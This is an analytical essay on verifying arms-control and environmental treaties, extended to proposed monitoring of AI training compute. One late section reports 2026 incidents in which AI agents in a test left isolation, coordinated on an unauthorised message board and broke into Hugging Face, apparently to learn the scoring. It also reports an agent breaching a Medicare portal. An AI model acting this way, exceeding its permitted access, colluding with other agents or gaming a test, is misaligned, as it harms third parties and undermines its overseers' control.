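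Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, so spies and newspapers could monitor compliance with the naval treaties. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory making commercial planes could quickly switch to bombers. Intrusive supervision of Germany after 1918 had shown that inspections could work, and France wanted them in any wider agreement. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would discover how few war supplies it had, a shortage the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

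Another possible explanation is that governments chose to limit offensive weapons. Coe and Vaynman found little sign of this in the conference transcripts and internal discussions they read. Negotiators never agreed on which weapons were offensive.

### Three inspections or seven

Seismic stations could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The dispute over these inspections helped keep underground tests out of the 1963 ban. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, while the United States suggested 20, according to Time. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer, saying that the West wanted to send in spies.

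Nikita Khrushchev revived it in a letter to President Kennedy on 19 December 1962, agreeing to two or three inspections a year, as the Arms Control Association recounts. He thought he was accepting an American proposal. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* describes two informal conversations, held without an interpreter, between the American negotiator Arthur Dean and a Soviet deputy foreign minister. The Soviet side understood Dean to have offered two to four inspections, but Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven, and in July Khrushchev refused to allow any.

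That March, The Harvard Crimson reported the American government's argument that it needed seven inspections to deter hidden tests below five kilotons. Some critics thought the demand looked unwarranted after advances in seismology. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers both numbers political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why science could not settle the matter. Suppose stations record 70 suspicious tremors a year and five of them are secret tests. Three inspections at random sites would have a 20 percent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 42 percent chance. Whether 20 percent is enough depends on what the cheater would gain from the tests and lose if caught. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious sites.

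The dispute does not show which game the superpowers were playing, because the Soviet government would have refused more inspections whether it feared spies or wanted to keep testing.

### Missiles in silos and at the factory gate

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, but Moscow rejected the inspections that came with it. American officials privately concluded that they did not want Soviet inspectors in American factories either. By 1972 the two countries could cap missile launchers without inspections, a change that Coe and Vaynman credit to satellites.

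*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) gives more weight to a change in the missiles. American intelligence reported in a 1962 estimate that analysts had already identified the main Soviet space launch sites, but that the space program and the military shared rockets and launch pads. By the early 1970s the military had moved its missiles into silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used open pads. Satellites improved in the same years, so we cannot fully separate the two explanations using these negotiations, but the 1962 estimate does show that finding the sites was not enough for verification.

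The two countries could not rely on silos to verify the intermediate-range missiles they negotiated over in the 1980s, because those missiles travelled on trucks that could move at night. The United States first demanded inspections at any time and place. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right, and some joked that the inspectors could demand to see the factory that made Froot Loops cereal. The CIA recommended dropping on-site inspections altogether.

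The Soviet Union posed a particular problem because it made the banned SS-20 missile in the same factory as the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two had identical first stages but second stages of different sizes, so American engineers developed a scanner for the factory gate that could measure the second stage without opening the missile's container. The scanner showed whether a missile was banned and revealed little else, though Soviet officials later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

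Soviet leaders also changed their minds about the risk. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in August 1986, General Akhromeev objected that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised some Soviet divisions were. The political leaders overruled him, having come to think that the military was mainly protecting itself from embarrassment. The scanner was therefore not the only reason for the INF Treaty, since Soviet leaders had become more willing to accept several kinds of inspection.

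### Confirming a warhead without revealing its design

Inspectors have had much less success with warheads. Under New START, they counted covered objects on the front of a missile and could use a radiation detector to confirm that an object was not nuclear. They never had to prove that an object was a real warhead. A treaty that limited stored warheads or required countries to dismantle them would need such proof, because a country could otherwise hand over fakes and keep the real ones.

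The radiation that would identify a warhead also reveals information about its materials and shape. One solution is to put a computer between the detector and the inspector, so that the inspector sees only a green or red light. Depending on the design, the light turns green if the measurements meet agreed conditions, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, or if they match those from a reference warhead. But the owner may fear that the device secretly stores the data, and the inspector may fear that the owner has rigged the light.

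In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that never records the secret. The owner loads each detector in advance with a hidden count, chosen so that a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total, apart from random variation. If a genuine warhead would add 3,000 neutrons at one point and 1,200 at another, the owner loads 2,000 and 3,800, so both end at 5,000. A fake gives uneven totals. The inspector decides at random which loaded detectors to use on the reference warhead and which on the object under test, so the owner cannot safely load a set that suits a fake. Researchers have tried the method on simple metal objects, but no treaty uses it.

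### How air samples exposed illegal CFC production

Members of the Montreal Protocol report each year how much of each controlled chemical they produced, imported and exported. The Ozone Secretariat calculates each country's consumption from these figures. A country that does not know about an illegal factory, or does not want to admit to one, will leave that factory's output out of its report. According to the reports, CFC production had ended by 2010.

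Air samples, however, pointed to new production of CFC-11. The gas breaks down in the atmosphere at a known rate, so without new production its concentration should have fallen faster each year, but by 2013 it was falling more slowly. NOAA (2021) describes how scientists used two monitoring networks, with 13 remote sites around the world, to estimate the extra emissions. Two sites in eastern Asia picked up polluted air, and researchers used wind data to trace it to its source. About half of the global increase came from eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

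| CFC-11 emissions, thousand tonnes a year | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 | 7 |
| Elevated years, from 2014 | 70 | 15 |
| 2019 | 52 | 5 |

Old refrigerators and insulating foam still leak CFC-11, so higher emissions alone did not prove new production. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn, Rigby et al., 2021) also covers two related chemicals. Carbon tetrachloride is the raw material for CFC-11, and factories usually make CFC-12 alongside it. Emissions of both rose and fell in a similar pattern, as one would expect from working factories.

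Scientists announced the rise in 2018, and the Chinese government cracked down on producers, as Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* reports. By 2019, eastern China's emissions had fallen back below their earlier level. NOAA could not rule out that some production continued, and the source of the other half of the increase remained unknown because of gaps in the monitoring network.

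Detecting the cheating took about five years, which would be far too slow for a missile treaty. It was fast enough here because the cheating did limited harm and gave no country a decisive advantage. NOAA expected the episode to add less than 2.5 percent to the chlorine that long-lived gases carry into the atmosphere. Sampling the air also avoids the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, since scientists can do it from outside a country without seeing inside its factories.

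### Measuring emissions without reducing them

Governments calculate most of their greenhouse gas emissions from records of activity. A power station that burns 1 million tonnes of coal, at 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of coal, emits 2.4 million tonnes. A national inventory adds up thousands of such estimates, and international experts review them. Fuel records make these figures fairly reliable for energy, but emissions from farms, forests and leaking gas pipes are much harder to estimate. The Paris Agreement requires its members to report every two years, except for the poorest countries and small island states.

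Satellites provide an independent check. They spot large methane leaks well, because a leak stands out against the small amount of methane normally in the air. Carbon dioxide emissions are harder to spot, because a big power station may raise the concentration above it by less than 1 percent, and plants absorb and release the gas all the time.

Better detection has not always led to action, even when the remedy is cheap. UNEP alerts governments and companies to large methane leaks, and in 2025 it reported that they had responded to about 12 percent of the alerts, up from 1 percent a year earlier.

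Coe and Vaynman's formula, though not designed for climate treaties, helps explain why good measurement produced so little. Detection deters cheating only if the cheater then loses something. If S is zero, the left side of the formula is zero even when τ is 100 percent. Canada left Kyoto without paying for excess emissions that everyone could see, and Paris has no penalty for missing a target.

### Two tests of a technology

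Military and civilian uses of AI can be hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 weapons technologies. They asked whether an observer can tell each technology's military use from its civilian use, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. When the uses look alike, monitoring has to be more intrusive, and intrusive monitoring exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

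| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell military from civilian | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: agreements rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell | Nuclear fuel production: states accept intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and satellites since 1970: a "dead zone" for agreements |

Weapons in orbit became harder to distinguish from other satellites. In the 1960s, satellites had few uses, and American analysts were confident they could recognise a Soviet orbital weapon. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also disable it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the United States refused. In a 1984 report, the Reagan administration said that inspections could expose sensitive information. Three rounds of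 talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

Of the five technologies in the dead zone, states agreed to ban only biological weapons, and that treaty has no inspection system. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. Inspectors may be unable to tell a military system from a civilian one without examining its inner workings, and governments will not want rivals to see software that they use everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they build, but acknowledge that other states could then respond only after the harm was done. Such limits would be of little use against a system that its makers had lost control of.

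Their pessimism applies best to rules about military AI. A limit on every large training run, civilian or military, would remove the need to tell the two apart. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could similarly have made land forces easier to monitor by banning all mechanised vehicles, but this would have left their economies without trucks. A limit on all large training runs would also sacrifice some civilian benefits.

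### Declared training runs

Daley examines a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and let each other monitor it. Both could still train whatever they liked, but neither would be surprised by the other. He assumes that both governments want this warning. But a country that was ahead and expected a lasting advantage from its next model would have little reason to warn the other.

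He places large AI data centres between missile silos and biotechnology. They are hard to overlook because they are big industrial sites that hold thousands of chips and use a lot of power. But the same chips may serve customers, researchers, intelligence agencies and the military. To check a declaration, inspectors might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The same information could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do secret work and how a company trains its best models.

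Daley warns of a cycle in which fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, leaving the other side less certain about compliance. Opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI can make this cycle worse, because a rival may be able to extract secrets from old monitoring data that looked harmless when inspectors collected it. Daley therefore wants monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from other information and let the inspected side see what they record and keep.

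The INF scanner shows that such a cycle can be avoided. But the scanner only had to measure one part of a missile, and nobody has found an equally simple sign of a prohibited training run.

### What training compute misses

Training compute, the computation used to train a model, is roughly six times the number of adjustable values in the model multiplied by the number of word fragments it learns from. Training a model with 1 trillion values on 17 trillion fragments takes about 10²⁶ operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes 2.9 million chip-days, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. An observer who knows the number of chips and how long they ran can estimate the size of a run without seeing the model.

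That estimate is only a rough guide to what the model can do, and it becomes less useful as training methods improve. If the computation needed for the same result halves each year, the run above would take about 360,000 chip-days after three years. A site with 10,000 chips could finish it in 36 days instead of 290. Negotiators could keep lowering the threshold, but the treaty would then cover more companies, and smaller sites would matter for verification.

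Monitoring training runs also misses the computation done when a model is used. Many recent models solve harder problems when they run longer on each answer. A company could use 100 times as much computation on a question and get a better result without any new training run to declare. Daley accepts that training compute is a temporary warning sign and that monitoring would have to change with the technology. A treaty could also count computation during use, but that would extend monitoring to ordinary commercial services and expose more of their secrets.

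Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from use. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from the successful ones. Much of the computation therefore resembles that used to serve customers.

### Methods under development in 2026

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) review eight proposals for international AI agreements. They divide verification into watching declared chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They think the first two are technically feasible because few companies make advanced chips and inspectors could, as a last resort, switch off a site they could not verify. They do not consider whether a government would allow this.

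Chips could be hidden in small data centres. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 leading chips from 2023, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI has located only about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, though it has traced 15.7 million to their owners. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with spies and legal powers should do better. If chip tracking works, governments would need to search thoroughly only once, when the agreement starts.

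*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes continuous on-site checks of declared chips. Inspectors would rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match the records. If 1 percent of the records are false, rerunning 200 chosen at random has an 87 percent chance of exposing at least one false record. But inspectors need access to the model and its data, or a trusted machine that can use them without revealing them. Rerunning also cannot catch work done on undeclared chips.

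Other researchers are trying to check the work from outside the chip.

- *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip, including cases in which training took place during declared customer service.
- *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes devices that would make a tamper-evident record of all data entering and leaving a data centre. Its authors had not yet built a demonstration device.

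Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that a company ran the declared computation while keeping the model secret. Producing a proof takes far more computing than the computation itself. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured how much computing the proofs require for running models, adjusting them and training small ones, and lists seven problems that researchers must solve before such proofs are practical.

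*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers 28 ways to verify limits on research as well as training. Limits on research are even harder to verify than limits on training, because a discovery that makes training more efficient may need few chips. The paper notes that the effectiveness of checks on chips depends on how much of the world's stock they cover.

Speed may matter as much as accuracy. Daley points out that an inspector who discovers a prohibited run after the company has trained and copied the model learns of the violation too late to give warning. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a short training run raises λ and a decisive lead raises W, and both make monitoring more demanding. Daley recommends that the two countries start testing verification methods together before they negotiate. Scientists did this for the comprehensive nuclear test ban, but it took them two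 decades.

| | What is observed | By whom | How fast cheating comes to light | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Explosions, launchers and missiles, but not stored warheads | Rivals' satellites and seismic stations; inspectors under some treaties | Hours for a large test; months or longer for hidden production | Few from satellites; potentially weapon designs and military weaknesses from inspections |
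| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Reported production and trade; gases in the air | Governments and independent scientists | About five years for CFC-11 | Almost none |
| Greenhouse gases | Fuel use and other activity; gases in the air | Governments, expert reviewers and satellite operators | Days or weeks for a large methane leak; more than a year for national totals | Few, mostly commercial |
| AI training (proposed) | Chips, power use, data traffic and declared work | Possibly a joint inspection body; none exists yet | Unproven, but it would have to be before training ends | Potentially models, training methods and military computing capacity |

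## Scientific discoveries that changed what states wanted

Scientific discoveries can change what a government believes about a danger. Before 1974 no government had a reason to limit CFCs, because nobody knew that they threatened the ozone layer. Trade bans, payments and inspections, by contrast, can change what a government gains from restraint without changing what it believes about the danger.

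Some discoveries create a new weapon or product, so they change the payoffs. Others correct a government's estimate of an existing harm. A finding may also leave estimates unchanged and only give a leader a good argument for a policy he already wanted. The order of events helps to distinguish these cases. If a finding changed minds, governments that had resisted a policy should start to support it soon afterwards.

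### The hydrogen bomb raised the prize and the danger

In October 1949 the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission recommended against a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to promise not to develop one. They thought that a test would probably be detectable, and that the United States could retaliate with its atomic bombs if another country broke the promise. President Truman ordered work to continue in January 1950.

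At that point nobody knew how to make the weapon work. Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller found a workable design in early 1951. Robert Oppenheimer, who had chaired the advisory committee, later said the design was "technically so sweet" that the argument ended. The first full test, in November 1952, released about 10 megatons, roughly 700 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb.

A more destructive weapon makes mutual restraint more valuable, but it can also make restraint harder to achieve. Suppose two states start with the assurance-game payoffs used earlier (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 1). The new weapon raises the payoff from arming alone to 5, but lowers the payoff to 0 when both arm and to −4 for a state that restrains alone. Mutual restraint's advantage over a race grows from 2 to 4, but the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

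In March 1954 the Soviet prime minister, Georgy Malenkov, said that a new world war would mean the end of world civilisation. At about the same time, physicists in the Soviet bomb program warned the leadership that around a hundred large hydrogen explosions could make the planet uninhabitable. Malenkov's rivals attacked his statement, and he retracted it within weeks. The Soviet Union tested its own two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

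### Fallout and the test ban

An American test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954 released 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers expected. Radioactive ash fell on Marshall Islanders and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. Scientists then traced fallout much further away, including in St. Louis, where researchers collected baby teeth and measured strontium-90, a radioactive element that the body stores in bone as if it were calcium. Their first results, published in November 1961, showed that the amount had risen in children born during the early 1950s. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov had calculated in 1958 that each megaton exploded in the air would eventually kill about 10,000 people.

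Fallout harmed the testing country's own citizens, so it gave each government a reason to stop testing even if its rival continued. That reason was not enough by itself, since both superpowers knew about fallout when they resumed atmospheric testing in 1961 and 1962.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 left both leaders looking for an agreement, which helps explain why they signed a treaty in 1963. The fallout measurements help explain why they banned the explosions that spread radioactivity around the world and continued testing underground. Scientists had changed estimates of the harm from one way of testing, but had barely affected what the governments wanted from the weapons.

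### Nuclear winter

In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that fires after a nuclear war would fill the air with smoke. In December 1983 five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published calculations in *Science* showing that this smoke could block sunlight and cause freezing temperatures over much of the Earth for months, an effect they called nuclear winter. Soviet scientists obtained similar results with a different kind of climate model. According to Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024), even an internal study at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory had found in August 1983 that a war with about 6,300 warheads could cool continental land by up to 30 °C.

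If the scientists were right, a successful first strike would ruin the attacker too. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) calls this "self-assured destruction". Ordinary deterrence depends on the victim's ability to retaliate. An attacker might hope to remove that ability with accurate missiles and good defences, but these would not protect its harvests from the smoke caused by its own strike.

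People drew different policies from the finding that nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter. Sagan called for cutting the world's arsenals to fewer than 1,000 weapons because he thought nuclear winter was very unlikely below that number, according to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985). The Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that the possible climate effects only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) quotes its warning against relaxing deterrence in the hope that fear of the climate effects would restrain Moscow. A report to the Pentagon found that planners choosing targets did not consider how much smoke and dust each would produce, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. A government that had accepted that its own attack could cause a nuclear winter would probably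 have begun by changing those plans.

The leaders' public remarks suggest more influence. In February 1985 President Reagan told *The New York Times* that nuclear winter was possible, and recalled a volcanic eruption that had brought snow in July. Gorbachev said in 2000 that American and Soviet models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us". *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023) uses both quotations to argue that the theory helped end the arms race. Robock and one co-author had worked on the original nuclear winter research.

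Gorbachev's remark came long after the event, but he had also named Sagan as an influence when he met Reagan in 1988, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Soviet leaders' views at the time are harder to establish. The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*, an American government paper of December 1984, said that their private views were unknown. The Pentagon suspected them of repeating American results for propaganda. Soviet authorities refused to tell their public about nuclear winter and put the activist Vladimir Brodsky on trial after he held demonstrations about it.

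Historians disagree about how much the theory of nuclear winter mattered. Lawrence Badash concluded that it did little to shape policy and argued that the Reagan administration even used it to promote missile defence, according to Knoblauch (2014). Paul Rubinson finds a larger effect in the Soviet Union, where the theory gave dissidents an argument against the government and may have given Gorbachev another reason to cut military commitments. But Gorbachev and his liberal advisers already wanted to end the arms race, according to *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* in Physics Today. The theory probably did more to give them an opportunity to act than to change their minds.

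Robock and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 does not explain the end of the arms race, because the arms race had already ended by then. However, Soviet economic trouble began well before the collapse, and the American stockpile had been shrinking since the late 1960s.

Later models softened the prediction to what some called "nuclear autumn", but the original prediction had already had its political effect, as The World (2016) notes. Since 2007, more detailed models have again predicted severe effects. In those that Robock and colleagues describe, 150 million tonnes of soot would keep much of the Northern Hemisphere below freezing in summer. Researchers at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory found that a war between India and Pakistan would have a negligible effect on the climate. The two groups mainly disagree about how much smoke would reach the stratosphere. The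 National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found relatively large uncertainty about fires and emissions, and a United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

Governments have shown little interest in the newer research, although its models are far better than those of 1983. Scouras and colleagues attribute the loss of interest mainly to the end of the Cold War. If so, much of the finding's earlier influence came from its timing.

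### Did the ozone hole produce the Montreal Protocol?

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 June 1974 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland publish the theory that CFCs destroy ozone |
| 22 March 1985 | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention, a promise to cooperate on ozone that sets no limits |
| 16 May 1985 | British scientists report that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station has fallen by about a third |
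| August–September 1987 | Research aircraft fly into the ozone hole to look for its cause |
| 16 September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol |
| 15 March 1988 | An international panel reports that CFCs are the main cause of the hole |
| June 1990 | Governments agree in London to end CFC use |

Much of the American response came before the discovery of the ozone hole, which people often say led to the treaty. Sunstein reports that American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half soon after the 1974 theory appeared, and the government's aerosol ban followed in 1978. Governments were already negotiating over ozone when the British team published its measurements. The discovery certainly drew attention to the negotiations, and it could have led to the treaty, which came 28 months later.

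In 1987 scientists still had three main explanations for the Antarctic ozone hole: solar activity, a change in winds, and chlorine from CFCs. The models that negotiators relied on predicted a slow, global thinning and could not produce a hole. Sunstein notes that scientific evidence supported the 50 percent cut in CFCs because it suggested very little ozone loss would follow. Negotiators could not have chosen that figure to repair the hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, also denied that the hole had driven the talks.

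Aircraft measurements established that CFCs were causing the ozone hole, because ozone inside it fell sharply where chlorine monoxide, a product of CFC breakdown, rose. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone had also declined over the populated northern latitudes. The new Montreal Protocol was too weak, since CFCs last for decades and halving their use would only have slowed the build-up of chlorine.

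Governments that had resisted strong limits then accepted them. In 1987 France, Italy and Britain had led European calls to wait for better evidence. In March 1989 the European Community agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and every member of the treaty accepted that goal the next year. Nine days after the panel's report, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, though progress on substitutes had made that decision easier. Of the findings discussed here, the cause of the hole is the most likely to have changed how much governments valued restraint. It did so after they had signed the treaty, and it led them to raise the required cut in CFCs from half to all.

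### Why certainty about climate change moved governments less

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the science for governments, reported in 1995 that the evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. In 2007 it put the chance that people had caused most of the recent warming at more than 90 percent. By the time it called human influence unequivocal in 2021, emissions had kept rising throughout the period since its 1995 report.

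Greater scientific certainty can increase the value of a treaty without removing the temptation to free ride. Suppose a cut in emissions costs a country 2.5 and, if emissions cause warming, brings each of ten countries a benefit of 1.2. A government that is 50 percent sure they do expects to gain 0.6 from its own cut, and the expected gain to all ten countries from that cut is 6. Complete certainty doubles these figures to 1.2 and 12. This makes the case for joint action much stronger, but a country that cuts alone still loses 1.3.

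A known danger line could change the game. Barrett (2012), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, illustrates this with an earlier experiment in which six players had €40 each and had to contribute €120 between them. If they fell short, each had a 90 percent chance of losing whatever was left. Under a treaty in which everyone gives €20, everyone would keep €20. If one player withdrew, the other five could cut their total contribution to €84 and leave the sixth to supply the missing €36. That player would keep only €4, so nobody would gain by withdrawing. In Barrett's words, "nature herself enforces" the agreement. In the experiment, the players could not communicate, and half of the ten groups failed to reach €120.

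Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how people behave when they don't know exactly where a tipping point lies. They put 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each, and every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed too few chips, every member lost €15. The number required averaged 150 in all five versions of the experiment, so groups always needed some of the €1 chips.

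Contributing an expensive chip cost a player €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the number of chips needed to avoid disaster could be anywhere in a range of 10, each additional chip within that range cut the chance of disaster by a tenth. Disaster would cost the player €15, so that reduction was worth €1.50. With a range of 20, it was worth only €0.75. The group therefore faced a coordination game if the range was narrower than 15.8 chips (15/0.95) and a prisoner's dilemma if it was wider.

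| Chips required | Value of one more chip to its owner in avoided losses | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 for the last chip needed | 8 of 10 | 98 percent |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80 percent |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55 percent |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46 percent |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18 percent |

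The results changed at the point the theory predicted. In the 145-to-155 version, the six groups that fell short of complete safety still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. When the range widened to 20 chips, every group suffered the loss.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found that uncertainty about the damage had little effect. A loss that might be anything from €10 to €20 still averages €15, and players can still avoid it by reaching a known target. The average loss does matter. If it were €150 instead of €15, the dividing line would move from 15.8 chips to about 158, and in theory even the widest range in the experiment could support cooperation.

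More precise warnings might help if players get them during the game. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), groups of six had to contribute enough money to avoid a disaster, knowing at first only that the required amount was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that it was within 30 percent of $120, which made no difference. Others learned that it was within 10 percent, and they contributed more and avoided disaster more often, though not reliably.

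A later experiment with 750 people found mixed effects of uncertainty. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell found no significant difference in contributions between groups that needed exactly 100 tokens and groups that needed somewhere between 50 and 150. Uncertainty did reduce contributions when the average requirement was 150. In two other versions, players learned midway that the average requirement had risen from 100 to 150, as if the danger were closer than scientists had thought. These players contributed more than groups that received no warning, but the increase may not be enough to avoid the danger.

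Scientists have not found a natural threshold at either the 2 °C limit that climate negotiators adopted in 2009 or the later 1.5 °C goal. Barrett and Dannenberg cite one estimate that the danger point for the polar ice sheets lies somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and the air already contains more than 420. Because the concentration is already within this wide range, a government cannot tell whether its next emissions cut will prevent a disaster, come too late or make no difference.

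### The AI incidents of 2026

Evidence about advanced AI would help a treaty most if it showed that racing endangers the country that wins. Incidents at OpenAI in 2026 provide some of this evidence. In July, AI agents taking one of the company's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". By mid-October it had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

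Governments responded in several ways. Australia learned in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June. Its prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and his government is planning stricter rules, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Also in September, the White House signed its voluntary accord with AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence the same month, but it has not become law. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the July attack foreseeable.

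These responses came after the break-in, but it may not have caused them. Neither the United States nor China has accepted a limit on the capability of its AI systems. The incidents have strengthened the case of people who already favoured strict rules, but have not yet persuaded the governments whose restraint a treaty would need.

The cause of the incidents is also open to dispute, as the cause of the ozone hole was in 1985. If one company had poor safeguards, as California alleges, ordinary regulation could fix the problem. If training methods that every developer uses make such behaviour likely, a country that wins the race would still face the danger. Researchers could help settle this by testing whether models from different companies, including Chinese ones, behave the same way under the same conditions.

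Rapid progress on international rules may have to wait for a crisis, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British research institute Chatham House. It points to the nuclear safety norms that followed the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 and the banking rules that followed the financial crisis of 2007–08. It also warns that crises often produce bad rules, or a disjointed response like the one to COVID-19. Governments should therefore prepare draft treaties, technical institutes and emergency contacts before one happens.

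The ozone treaty supports the advice about preparation, because governments already had a treaty with a procedure for tightening its limits when scientists found the cause of the ozone hole. It fits the larger claim less well, because governments agreed to the first cuts in 1987, when they knew about the hole but scientists had not yet shown that CFCs caused it. Chernobyl is also a limited precedent. Within five months of the accident, governments had agreed to notify one another of nuclear accidents, but the agreement did not require them to give up a technology that promised an advantage over their rivals. A crisis in which people permanently lost control of an AI system would leave nobody able to negotiate afterwards.

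### Danger, advantage and the missing line

Wilkinson and colleagues describe advanced AI as both a prize and, for the country that loses the race, an existential risk. Evidence that a system is dangerous is often also evidence that it is powerful. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published in December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and the institute had switched off the models' safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The same result may persuade a safety official to slow down and an intelligence agency to try to get the next model first.

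RAND's model shows how the two readings can cancel out. In the earlier example, an incident that raised a country's estimate of the harm c from 1 to 3 would turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, because c would then exceed the gain of 2 from accelerating alone. But if the incident also raised the estimated value of being first from 10 to 18, that gain would double to 4. It would still exceed c, so the game would remain a prisoner's dilemma, with more at stake.

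Nobody knows where a danger line for AI lies, or whether there is only one. Companies have set capability thresholds, and the institute's results support OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both models, yet GPT-6.2 Astra is available to the public. Such a threshold marks where a company has promised more precautions, which may be well before or after the point where people could lose control. Researchers also cannot safely find that point by trial and error. Sagan (1983) similarly observed that nobody could verify the long-term effects of nuclear war through repeated experiments.

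The threshold experiments suggest that general warnings about AI will do less for cooperation than evidence of which systems are dangerous and which are not. In Barrett's theory, however, the prospect of a large enough loss can support cooperation even when the threshold is very uncertain, provided that everyone knows a level of restraint that is certainly safe. Governments that believed advanced AI could kill everyone might therefore agree to stop well short of any plausible threshold. They would first have to agree that the loss could be that large, and on a safe place to stop.
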